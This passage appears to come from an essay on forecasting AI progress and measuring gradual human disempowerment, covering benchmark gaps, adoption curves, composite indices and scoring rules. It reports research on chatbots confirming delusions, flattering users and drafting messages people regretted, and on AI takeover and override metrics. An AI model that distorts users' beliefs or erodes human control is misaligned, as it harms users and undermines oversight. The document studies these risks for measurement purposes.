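How far open models trail closed ones depends on the test. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a general index of ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On that index, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, and V4 Pro, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched one from 2.2 months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that in cybersecurity the same two models matched closed models released four to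 seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A forecast of a three-month gap would have been about right by the first measure and one to four months too low by the second.

*How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are secret, but only four to six months behind on public ones. This is possibly because developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. If so, the private benchmarks give the better estimate of the gap.

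The gap between open and closed models also depends on the date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index peaked at 9.8 months around December 2024, when DeepSeek released its V3 model. But *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Both could be right, because the gap grows by a month every month until someone releases a better open model, and then drops at once. Suppose an open model matches a three-month-old closed model on release, and no better open model appears for four months. By then the gap is seven months. The answer to a question about the gap on 31 December therefore depends partly on whether a company releases its model just before or just after New Year.

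An average over a longer period avoids this problem. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months, or 7 points. The gaps in months and points can also move in different directions. A gap of 8 points and four months means closed models were gaining about two points a month. If they started gaining four points a month and open models stayed 8 points behind, the gap in months would shrink to two.

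Forecasters of the gap between open and closed models need to specify the test and its version, the date or averaging period, and the unit. They also need to say which models count, since companies may use closed models internally that they haven't released. Finally, they need to say whether they are measuring back from today's best open model or forward from today's best closed model. Analysts can immediately work out the age of the closed model that today's best open model has matched, but they can't know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model until one does.

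Some decisions depend less on the gap than on whether an open model can do a particular thing. According to an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. A question about when an open model will first carry out a specific attack would probably cause fewer disputes than one about the gap.

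Even a precise figure for the gap measures only what open models can do, not who uses them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that people will increasingly use open models to automate repetitive tasks, and proposes measuring this by open models' share of the AI API market. Scoring that prediction would require a starting share, an end date and a rule for which tasks count as repetitive.

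### The ceiling problem

The use of a new technology often follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it runs out of new users. The standard formula is

y = K / (1 + A·e^(−rt)),

where y is the share of people or firms using the technology at time t. K is the ceiling, the share that y approaches but never passes. A sets the starting point, since y is K/(1 + A) when t is zero, and r sets the speed. At any moment, y is growing at a proportional rate of r(1 − y/K). Growth is therefore almost exponential while y is far below the ceiling, and its rate has halved by the time y is halfway there.

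Suppose one forecaster expects a ceiling of 20% (A = 19, r ≈ 0.78) and another expects a ceiling of 80% (A = 79, r ≈ 0.71). Their forecasts are:

| Year | Ceiling of 20% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 7% | 8% |
| 4 | 11% | 14% |
| 5 | 14% | 25% |
| 8 | 19% | 63% |

In the first three readings, the forecasts differ by at most 0.05 percentage points, far too little for a survey to detect. When t is small, A·e^(−rt) is much larger than 1, so y is roughly (K/A)·e^(rt). We can therefore estimate r and the ratio K/A from early data, but not K itself, and K/A is almost the same for the forecasts, at 20/19 and 80/79.

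If adoption follows the higher curve, the forecaster who expected a ceiling of 20% will be almost exactly right for two years but wrong by 44 points in year 8. A scorer can't distinguish the two forecasts by their early accuracy, whether scoring each date separately or the whole path. To address this, the scorer could collect forecasts for late dates at the start and publish how far the rival forecasts differ at each date. If the margin of error is one point, the first reading that could help settle the dispute comes in year 4.

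Adoption growth in the third year gives a slightly earlier hint of which ceiling applies, since it is 76% under the lower ceiling and 94% under the higher one. But a recession could also slow adoption, and the ceiling may rise as AI becomes able to do more kinds of work.

The US Census Bureau's survey of firms shows how hard such hints are to read. Poleg found in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* that the trend had steepened from 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points a year around August 2024, though he calls the date of the break exploratory. Allen (2026) found in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, that growth slowed in the second quarter of 2025. An S-curve with either a low or a high ceiling could have fitted those data.

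A ceiling can also be implicit in an economic forecast. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimates that AI could substantially affect work that accounts for 40% of GDP. It projects that AI's contribution to annual productivity growth will peak at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fade as adoption saturates. A forecaster who assumes a much higher ceiling might predict nearly the same growth through 2031, so scoring well over that period would be little evidence for the later decline.

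### Firms, workers and hours

Forecasters also need to agree on what y measures. Allen compared three surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau's survey covers firms of all sizes, the Real-Time Population Survey covers individuals, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty covers senior executives.

| What the survey measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI every day in the previous week | 12% |
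| Firms that used AI in any business function | 18% |
| Workers who used generative AI for work at all | 41% |
| Workforce employed by firms that used large language models | 54% |
| Workforce employed by firms that used any AI | 78% |

Part of the difference comes from firm size, because large firms use AI more. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ 56% of the workforce. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weighted firms by number of employees, which raised the Census Bureau's figure from 18% to 32%. That accounts for only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census figure and the 78% from executives. Allen suggests that question wording also matters, and that executives may feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

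The effect of wording is unusually clear in the Census Bureau's survey of firms. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in any business function, and measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). A forecast that adoption would pass 15% by the end of the year would have come true because of the new wording.

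The two series also can't be joined with a single multiplier, because the jump was 47% in professional services but 159% in manufacturing. The St. Louis Fed's economists also tried using European data, since European officials ask firms about both production and general use. The European relationship between the two implied that 34% of US firms were using AI for some purpose in early 2025, twice what the Census Bureau measured with its new question at the end of the year. One likely reason is that the European survey lists eight specific technologies, which may remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

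More recent figures vary in the same way. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. In February 2026 Gallup found that half of US employees used AI at work at least occasionally (Tom's Hardware, *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*). Only 13% used it daily (Tech Newsday, *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, 2026).

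Measures of depth are lower still. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but it assisted with only 6.3% of all work hours and saved 2.2% of them. St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that at least a fifth of workers used AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half used it in only 40% of occupations. Epoch AI surveyed 1,106 US workers and found that AI rarely did most or all of a task. The share of workers who use AI at all could therefore be approaching its ceiling while AI still does very little of the work, and even high figures for depth would not show whether people had lost influence.

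The choice of what to count also matters with AI companies' data. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compares countries using Anthropic's figures for Claude use per 100,000 working-age people and Microsoft's figures for the share of working-age people who use any of several AI tools. A heavy user may add a lot to the first measure but counts only once in the second. The paper also scores each country on how exposed its work is to AI. On Microsoft's measure, a country with a score 0.10 higher had about 20 more users per 100 working-age people. This relationship could serve as a baseline for judging national forecasts.

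### Scoring the adoption forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has produced some of the most useful forecasts of AI adoption. The Forecasting Research Institute polls its members, who include over 300 experts and 60 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. Among other things, the Institute asks them what share of US work hours generative AI will assist. The experts' median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction market based on the question. If the survey now used to settle the question ends, the rules let a panel choose "a similar study" instead.

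The figure for the end of 2025 was 5.7%, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The median expert was therefore 1.7 points too low, or 0.51 doublings. But *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that the organisers had shown forecasters a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, taken from an early draft of a study. A later draft implied 4.1%. So

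expected growth = log₂(4 / 2) = 1.00 doublings

actual growth = log₂(5.7 / 4.1) = 0.48 doublings.

The experts' forecasts were half a doubling too low for the level and half a doubling too high for growth. Todd says that most people expected too little on this question. That is true of the level, but the error in the starting figure is more than enough to explain the miss. Experts who had seen the right figure might have predicted slower growth, so we can't know how far off they would have been.

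The later forecasts still look plausible. If the share of assisted hours keeps rising by the same number of points each year, it will be about 8% at the end of 2027 and 12% at the end of 2030. If it keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will be about 9% and then 20%. These projections differ by only a point in 2027, so the 2027 result won't help much in choosing between them for 2030. Todd's forecast of 12% for 2027 would require the share to grow more than one and a half times as fast as it has been.

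For 2030, the experts' typical 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. A standard proper score for a percentile forecast q, at level τ, gives a penalty of τ(y − q) if the outcome y is above q and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below. For the 75th percentile of 28%, the penalty would be 0.75 × 10 = 7.5 if the outcome were 38%, and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 if it were 18%. Because the penalty at this percentile is three times as large when the outcome is above the forecast as when it is below by the same amount, forecasters do best by choosing a number they think the outcome has a 75% chance of staying under.

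Traders on Manifold were even less certain. In *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, they put 15% on a share below 10% and 20% on "Other", which presumably means more than half of all hours. Only a few people had traded, using play money.

The Census Bureau also collects forecasts, by asking firms whether they expect to be using AI within six months. At the start of 2025, about 9% expected to, and Allen found that adoption at the end of June was in line with this. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18% of firms used AI and 22% expected to within six months. By 3 May the figure was 19.8%, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The firms' forecast was 2.2 points too high, slightly worse than a forecast of no change, which was 1.8 points too low. But on average only about four and a half of the six months had passed. If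 adoption kept growing at the same speed, it would reach about 20.3% six weeks later, in mid-June, and the firms' forecast would have the smaller error, at 1.7 points against 2.3.

Adding up yes-or-no answers is also a poor way to forecast a share. If every firm thought it had a 40% chance of adopting AI, every firm might answer no, even though about 40% would adopt it.

Forecasts about smaller groups are harder to score because the data are noisy. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, Bick, Blandin and Deming report that the share of assisted hours among life, physical and social scientists rose from 3.2% in the third quarter of 2025 to 12.7% two quarters later, then fell to 10.1%. Actual habits probably didn't change that quickly, so a forecaster could earn a good or bad score on such a question mostly through sampling error.

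Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion by July. Revenue can grow much faster than the number of users if existing users spend more, for example by running AI agents all day. A forecaster who correctly predicted the number of users could therefore still be badly wrong about how much they use AI.

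### Testing whether organisations set the pace

Some forecasters expect AI's abilities to improve quickly but its effects to arrive slowly. In a survey described in Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, economists gave a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet forecast economic growth barely above recent trends, which they explained partly by slow diffusion. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) similarly argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of AI's effects.

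Slow adoption alone wouldn't show that organisations set the pace of AI use, because it could also mean that AI isn't yet good enough at most jobs. A fairer test would use a prediction on which the two explanations differ. If organisations set the pace, use should keep growing at about the same rate even when capability improves faster, whereas if capability sets the pace, use should speed up too.

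Assisted work hours grew by about 0.6 doublings between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, or 0.35 a year. Suppose that AI capability, on some agreed measure, then improves twice as fast for two and a half years. The share of assisted hours should rise from 6.3% to about 12% by the end of 2028 if organisations set the pace, or to about 21% if capability sets the pace and use responds in proportion. Kapoor and colleagues and their critics could each give a probability distribution for the share, and the CRPS would show whose was closer. They would also have to agree in advance on the longest plausible delay, so that the critics couldn't claim to have been wrong only about timing if the share reached just 12%.

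Even then, a result of 12% could have a different cause, such as regulation or the cost of computing. To test the role of organisations directly, researchers could study firms in the same industry that use the same model, some of which have redesigned their work around AI while others have only bought access. They would compare the redesigned firms' gain in output per hour with the other firms' gain when a better model comes out. Kapoor and colleagues' argument implies that the first gain should be larger. Better-managed firms are probably more likely to redesign their work, though, so the comparison would be more convincing if a large company redesigned the work of randomly chosen offices first.

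## Indicator dashboards and composite indices

No single statistic shows whether people are losing influence over the economy, culture and the state, so researchers have proposed tracking gradual disempowerment with several at once. An *indicator* is a measurable quantity used as evidence about something nobody can measure directly. A dashboard displays indicators side by side, while a *composite index* rescales, weights and combines them into one number.

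### Building an index

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, divides the work into ten steps. Builders first define the concept they want to measure, so they can tell which statistics belong in the index. They then choose indicators, fill gaps in the data and check which indicators move together. Next they put the indicators on a common scale, weight them and combine them. The remaining steps are mostly checks, including a test of how much the result depends on the earlier choices.

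One common way to rescale an indicator is to fix a worst and a best value and place each reading between them:

score = 100 × (reading − worst) / (best − worst).

Another method is to subtract an indicator's average from each reading and divide by the standard deviation. With this method, builders have to reverse any indicator for which lower is better, as *Configurations, not thresholds* (2026) did with industrial disputes in a study of central and eastern European economies.

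Weights can come from statistical analysis, opinion polls or experts. In one method from the handbook, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the indicators. Metaculus used a similar method at a workshop on whether the world will be ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Each participant had ten points to distribute among possible forecasting questions. Questions about safety legislation and a public list of AI incidents tied for first place, though participants disagreed about what readiness meant.

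The usual way to combine scores is a weighted average, which lets a high score make up for a low one. A geometric mean allows less of this. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of √(90 × 10) = 30. In an index of disempowerment, using an ordinary average assumes that people who have lost all control of the state can make up for it with more influence over culture.

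Mazziotta (2024) justifies combining indicators by pointing out that the human eye can't see more than three dimensions. A dashboard doesn't impose its builder's weights, but readers then have to weigh the indicators themselves, and two readers may weigh them differently without noticing.

### How the weights can reverse a trend

Imagine an index of human influence in one country, with three indicators and invented figures:

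| Indicator (worst and best values) | 2026 | 2030 | Score in 2026 | Score in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income (40%, 65%) | 60% | 55% | 80 | 60 |
| Voter turnout (40%, 90%) | 62% | 71% | 44 | 62 |
| Share of AI errors that officials catch (0%, 100%) | 70% | 64% | 70 | 64 |

One analyst gives half the weight to income, because it indicates how much the economy still depends on people, and a quarter to each of the other two indicators. Another gives half to turnout, because voters who still control the law could redistribute income or restrict AI. Both choices fit Kulveit and colleagues' account, but the first analyst's index falls from 68.5 to 61.5, while the second's rises from 59.5 to 62. If officials' errors keep a quarter of the weight, the index rises whenever turnout's weight is more than about 43%.

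Rescaling can also reverse the trend. If the first analyst used 0% and 100% as the worst and best values for income, the income score would fall by 5 points instead of 20, and the index would rise from 58.5 to 59. A narrow scale magnifies every change in an indicator, so it has the same effect as giving that indicator extra weight, although few readers would recognise this.

Builders can check for such reversals by recalculating the index with different weights. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a review of laws against misinformation, gives each country five points if the state can imprison offenders, three if it can fine them and fewer for milder powers. Counting every power equally produced the same regional pattern, with the highest averages in Africa and the Asia-Pacific. That supports the regional comparison, though individual countries' scores could still shift. The invented index above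 would fail this check, as would Foretell's measure of US-China tensions, whose average doubled when two of its weights were swapped.

### Symptoms and ingredients

Some indicators are symptoms of a hidden quantity, while others help to produce it. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, illustrate the difference with people's perception of their own health. Someone who feels healthy will tend to rate their health highly and say they are satisfied with it, so those answers are symptoms. A stay in hospital is a cause, because it changes how healthy the person feels. If η is the hidden quantity, a symptom y follows

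y = α + λη + ε,

where λ is how strongly the symptom responds and ε is everything else that affects it. For causes x₁, x₂ and so on, the equation runs the other way:

η = α + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ.

The last term, ζ, covers unmeasured causes. In a third type, the composite, the builder defines the quantity of interest as the weighted sum. A composite has no ζ, and the builder chooses its weights rather than estimating them as causal effects.

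If two indicators are symptoms of the same thing but move in opposite directions, at least one is probably noisy or broken, and the builder can often replace it without changing what the index measures. Indicators that are ingredients of the thing being measured can move in opposite directions without any error. In an index of human influence, for example, workers' income share and voter turnout needn't rise and fall together, and removing either one changes what "human influence" means.

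Most proposed indicators of disempowerment measure things that make up human influence, so anyone combining them into an index has to decide whether the index defines human influence or only estimates it. If it's an estimate, it needs a term, ζ, for the part of human influence that the indicators miss. That part might include ways of losing influence that don't appear in official statistics.

### Proposals for tracking disempowerment

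Question writers have instead asked about single events. One example, from a study of conditional trees, is Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* An index would need to detect the losses that come before such an event.

The website *Tracking AI Influence* is the simplest example. It collects indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems, alongside recent news about AI in government and business. The site cites gradual disempowerment as its motivation, but a gain in AI's influence doesn't always mean an equal loss of people's influence. An adviser can gain influence over a client's decisions while helping the client get what they want.

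In August 2025 David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that another co-author, Deger Turan, was working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index with several other people. Duvenaud thought it was a very hard problem, because they would have to define what it means for a group to want something, then work out what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. Metaculus, where Turan is chief executive, lists indexes for AI diffusion, AGI readiness and threats to US democracy, but none for disempowerment.

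In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025) propose an index of power among the groups that shape AI, such as technology companies, academics and civil society. They start from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition, under which A has power over B if A can get B to do something that B otherwise wouldn't. The index's dimensions include the resources behind A's power, the means A uses, which parts of B's behaviour A can affect and how likely A is to succeed. They have completed only the first of the handbook's ten steps. For the rest, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds.

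The index would mainly track how concentrated power is among people. It could rise sharply because a few executives had gained control over everyone else, even if AI systems had no independent influence, and it could stay flat while every group lost influence to AI at the same rate.

### RAND's model of decisive groups

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. Its model is about *decisive coalitions*, groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would leave it unable to settle the decision. Moon and Boudreaux, who work at the American research organisation RAND, propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

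On a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten. Suppose AI systems take over two of the seats. One of the ten coalitions is then entirely human, six contain two people and three contain one. The three people can still decide everything if they agree. If an AI takes a third seat, the remaining people can't decide anything alone, and the three AI systems can settle any matter without a human vote. The human share of seats has dropped only from 60% to 40%, but the loss of people's power to decide alone is a reason to put the cut-off at the third seat, which a cut-off at 50% adoption lacks.

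Moon and Boudreaux call this process AI enfranchisement. A second process is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people are involved. If the committee shrank from five people to three, its minimal coalitions would shrink from three people to two. The third is agenda control, in which AI affects which options people consider. Five people might vote on every proposal after an AI had cut a list of forty to two. A count of votes would show full human control, so a measure of agenda control would need a record of the discarded options. An organisation could also occasionally give the committee the full list and see how often it chose something the AI had removed.

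In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could be one human dictator, so the end state indicates disempowerment by AI only when combined with data on who belongs to the coalition. The metrics also suit boards and legislatures better than markets or culture, where no rule specifies whose agreement is enough.

In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux suggests some trends that would be easier to collect data on: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making.

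Even a perfect measure of current influence would leave part of the thesis untested. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the level of human agency, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the probability that people will lose it permanently. A society could have little agency for ten years and then recover, or have a lot of agency while losing the skills it would need to recover from a later loss. Moon and Boudreaux recommend checking directly whether organisations could restore human decision-making. For example, a hospital could switch off its scheduling AI for a day and time how long the staff took to cope.

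### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

The first large-scale measurements cover individuals, not institutions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors, Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, also worked on the original gradual disempowerment paper.

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They mostly measured the *potential* for these harms, because transcripts seldom show what someone truly values. For example, they would rate the potential to distort reality as severe if Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, and the potential to distort actions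 as severe if a user was handing over many decisions in different areas of life.

A small AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be off by more than one level only on the severe cases.

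Severe potential to distort reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments and severe potential to distort actions were both rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for reality distortion would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

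The researchers also looked for evidence that the harm had actually happened, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and said the words weren't their own. These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

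Sharma and colleagues studied the trend using more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic keeps rated conversations for longer. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025. It rose partly because users talked more about high-risk subjects, but it also rose within those subjects. The timing roughly matched the release of two new Claude models, though the rise was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it.

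The trend could also come from a change in who gives ratings. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 rated conversations are potentially disempowering and 400 are complaints about basic failures. If a better model eliminates those failures, 30 of the remaining 600 are potentially disempowering, so the share rises from 3% to 5% even though the number of disempowering conversations hasn't changed. Sharma and colleagues couldn't rule out such an explanation, or the possibility that users had become more willing to reveal their problems.

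The December 2025 figure is a better starting point for forecasters because it comes from a random sample. Around 1,100 conversations had severe potential to distort reality, so sampling error is only about 6% of the figure in either direction. The researchers published their prompts, and someone could repeat the study a year later. But they would need to rate the conversations with the same version of Opus, since a newer model might classify moderate and severe cases differently.

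This would still be a forecast about conversations with one chatbot. Sharma and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment as more permanent and structural than anything they measured. They suggest the two could be linked because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone. If the people in those teams no longer act on their own values, a growing share of important work could drift away from what people want.

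### Adoption or disempowerment?

Most statistics about AI in society measure adoption, which can rise whether AI is helping people or pushing them aside. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of everyone using AI to write all their code. They might no longer control what they build, or they might be building exactly what they want much faster. Boudreaux worries about losing agency to AI, but feels he has gained agency himself because he can now make apps and simulations.

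Lost skills are ambiguous in the same way. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who rely on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars are no less able to go where they want. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) concludes that researchers need to find where people hand decisions to AI, rather than assume that they do. *I started with a workplace question*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for indicators of how often AI shapes consequential decisions and how much influence people keep.

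Two possible remedies are to interview people in each sector about how they use AI and to ask them whether they feel disempowered. Relying on self-report is risky, though, because it works worst when someone has been successfully misled. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowering potential higher approval than average. Approval was also above average when users had adopted false beliefs, and most of those users never expressed regret.

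A third remedy is to plant errors that a human reviewer ought to notice and count how many the reviewer misses. This would help interpret the override rate that Boudreaux suggests tracking. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so the reviewer overrides 8% of its recommendations. The override rate would fall to 3.2% if the AI improved until it was wrong in only 4% of cases, but also if the AI didn't improve and the reviewer stopped paying attention and caught only 32% of the errors. Planted errors would distinguish the two cases, because the reviewer would catch 80% of them in the first and 32% in the second.

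Detecting smaller changes would take many planted errors. With 100 a year, a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 75% could easily be chance, whereas with 1,000 a year it probably wouldn't be. A more serious problem, raised by a commenter on the post, is that planted errors mostly test for failures someone has already thought of and miss the effects of institutional incentives. An official might notice a mistake but keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it to a department that takes months to respond. An auditor could partly address this by waiting to see whether anyone corrects the planted error, instead of stopping once someone flags it.

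### Turning a dashboard into a test

A dashboard contains no forecasts, so even one with excellent indicators cannot be used on its own to score anyone. If the invented index above existed, someone who had warned of disempowerment could cite falling wages in 2030, and a sceptic could cite rising turnout. The index would test their views only if each of them published an expected path for every indicator in advance, preferably with a range, and they agreed on the weights, the scales and what to do if a data source disappears.

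The scorer should compare forecasts with outcomes for each indicator before combining anything. Suppose a forecaster predicts 2030 scores of 70 for income, 52 for turnout and 64 for officials' errors. With equal weights, the predicted index is 62, which is exactly right. But the forecaster was ten points too high on income and ten too low on turnout. The average of the three absolute errors is 6.7, which is a much fairer score than the index's error of zero.

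Indicators deserve more weight when the rival views predict different values for them. People who expect disempowerment and people who expect AI to remain a useful tool may both predict that AI will assist with 20% of work hours in 2030, but only the first group might expect officials' catch rate to fall from 70% to 50%.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) comes close to stating a path for institutional capacity. Its model assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity each year, which would leave 66% after five years if the loss compounds. But the paper also tries rates from 3% to 15%, which would leave from 86% to 44%. The evidence for 8% is thin, since one of the studies behind it measured individuals losing 10–15% of a skill per month. The paper suggests observable proxies for capacity, but forecasters would need to decide in advance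 how far each proxy should move when capacity falls by 8%.

The way an index handles missing data can affect its value. *Configurations, not thresholds* averages whatever indicators are available for each country and year. If the invented index did this with equal weights and lost its turnout data, its 2026 value would jump from 64.7 to 75 without any change in the country. A safer rule is to calculate the change from one year to the next using only the indicators available in both. Replacing an ingredient, unlike replacing a symptom, changes the concept, so the builder should probably end the old series and start a new one.

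Metaculus avoids some of these problems by building its indexes out of forecasting questions. An index runs from −100 to 100, and its author gives each question a weight and decides whether a Yes raises or lowers the index. For example, if a Yes counts as 100 and a No as −100, a question with a 70% probability contributes 70 − 30 = 40 before weighting. Every question eventually resolves, so the forecasters receive ordinary scores, but nobody scores the author's claim that the questions together measure "readiness".

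The most developed of these indexes covers threats to American democracy. According to Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index*, the political scientists at Bright Line Watch chose 39 indicators in six areas, and Metaculus offered $10,000 in prizes for accurate forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's review, *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index*, found the forecasts more believable than the index's history. Metaculus had calculated values for 2021–2024 by checking how many of the events in questions written in 2025 had happened in those years. The questions naturally focused on the threats of 2025, such as bribes paid through cryptocurrencies, so earlier years could look healthier than they were.

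An index of disempowerment would have the same problem if its designers chose indicators after reading about the latest worrying uses of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten, a fixed set of questions will become more trustworthy with time, because nobody in 2025 could have selected questions to suit the politics of 2035. It also calls for a policy on adding new questions. But a fixed set has a drawback when the subject is AI, since people might lose influence in ways that nobody foresaw when choosing the questions.

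### When indicators become targets

Once people have a reason to improve an indicator, they may do so without improving what it was meant to measure. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes decisions. A bank could meet such a rule by having an employee approve every loan that its AI recommends. The share of decisions with human approval would rise to 100%, even if the time employees spent on each one fell from six minutes to twenty seconds.

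Planted errors are also vulnerable if reviewers learn what they look like. The ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study are vulnerable because an AI company could train its models to avoid whatever the published prompts flag. The measured rate of disempowerment would then fall even if the models were only flattering people in subtler ways. Approval ratings are the wrong target because users prefer some disempowering conversations, so training a model to maximise approval could make those conversations more common. When Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to represent human preferences, selecting the responses it scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering responses much.

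Forecasters can correctly predict an indicator that has been distorted. Someone who expects banks to add token reviewers will correctly predict 100% human approval, which a careless reader might mistake for a forecast of strong human control. A better design would pair each public target with a measure that the organisation can't prepare for, such as an outside audit on an unannounced date, and ask forecasters to predict both. A growing gap between the two would be a sign of gaming.

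### Averages when futures diverge

The AI risk researcher Malcolm Murray has pointed out that averages mislead when possible futures diverge. Suppose half the experts in a group expect an index of human influence to be 80 in 2040, because institutions will have adapted, and the other half expect 20, because competition will have pushed people out. Their average forecast is 50, which none of them expects. If the outcome is 80, the average has an error of 30, whereas a forecast that gives 50% to each value has a CRPS of 15. Publishing only the average would also hide the disagreement from policymakers, who might prepare for a moderate decline when they need a plan for each outcome.

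Averages across sectors can mislead in the same way. An index of 70 might mean that people have moderate influence everywhere, or that they have complete control of half the sectors while the rest score 40. If losses of influence spread between sectors, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, the second situation could be much more dangerous. Forecasters could predict the lowest sector's score as well as the average, since an early loss would probably show up there first.

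## Conditional trees and the value of an indicator

A dashboard shows how its indicators are moving, but not how much any of them should change someone's view of the distant future. To find out, researchers can ask forecasters for the probability of a distant outcome twice, once assuming that an earlier event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. A *conditional tree* links several such pairs of forecasts in chronological order.

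### From a cluster to a tree

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* explains that Tetlock's clusters of small questions are meant to give early signs of which imagined future is emerging. The questions in a cluster have no order, however. For a cluster about AI disrupting white-collar work by 2040, Karger and colleagues used three warning signs. Experts had picked each sign because they expected it to correlate strongly with the outcome and weakly with the other two, but nobody had to say what would follow if only one of the three appeared.

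In a tree, forecasters do have to say this. Karger and colleagues give an illustrative tree that ends in an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2070. It first asks whether AI will score above 70% on a programming test by 2030, and puts the chance at 50%. It then asks whether the world economy will be growing by more than 15% a year by 2045. The chance of that is 45% if AI passes the test and 10% if it doesn't. This gives four paths:

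| AI passes the test | Growth above 15% | Probability of this path | Probability of catastrophe on this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 22.5% | 20% |
| Yes | No | 27.5% | 8% |
| No | Yes | 5% | 5% |
| No | No | 45% | 1% |

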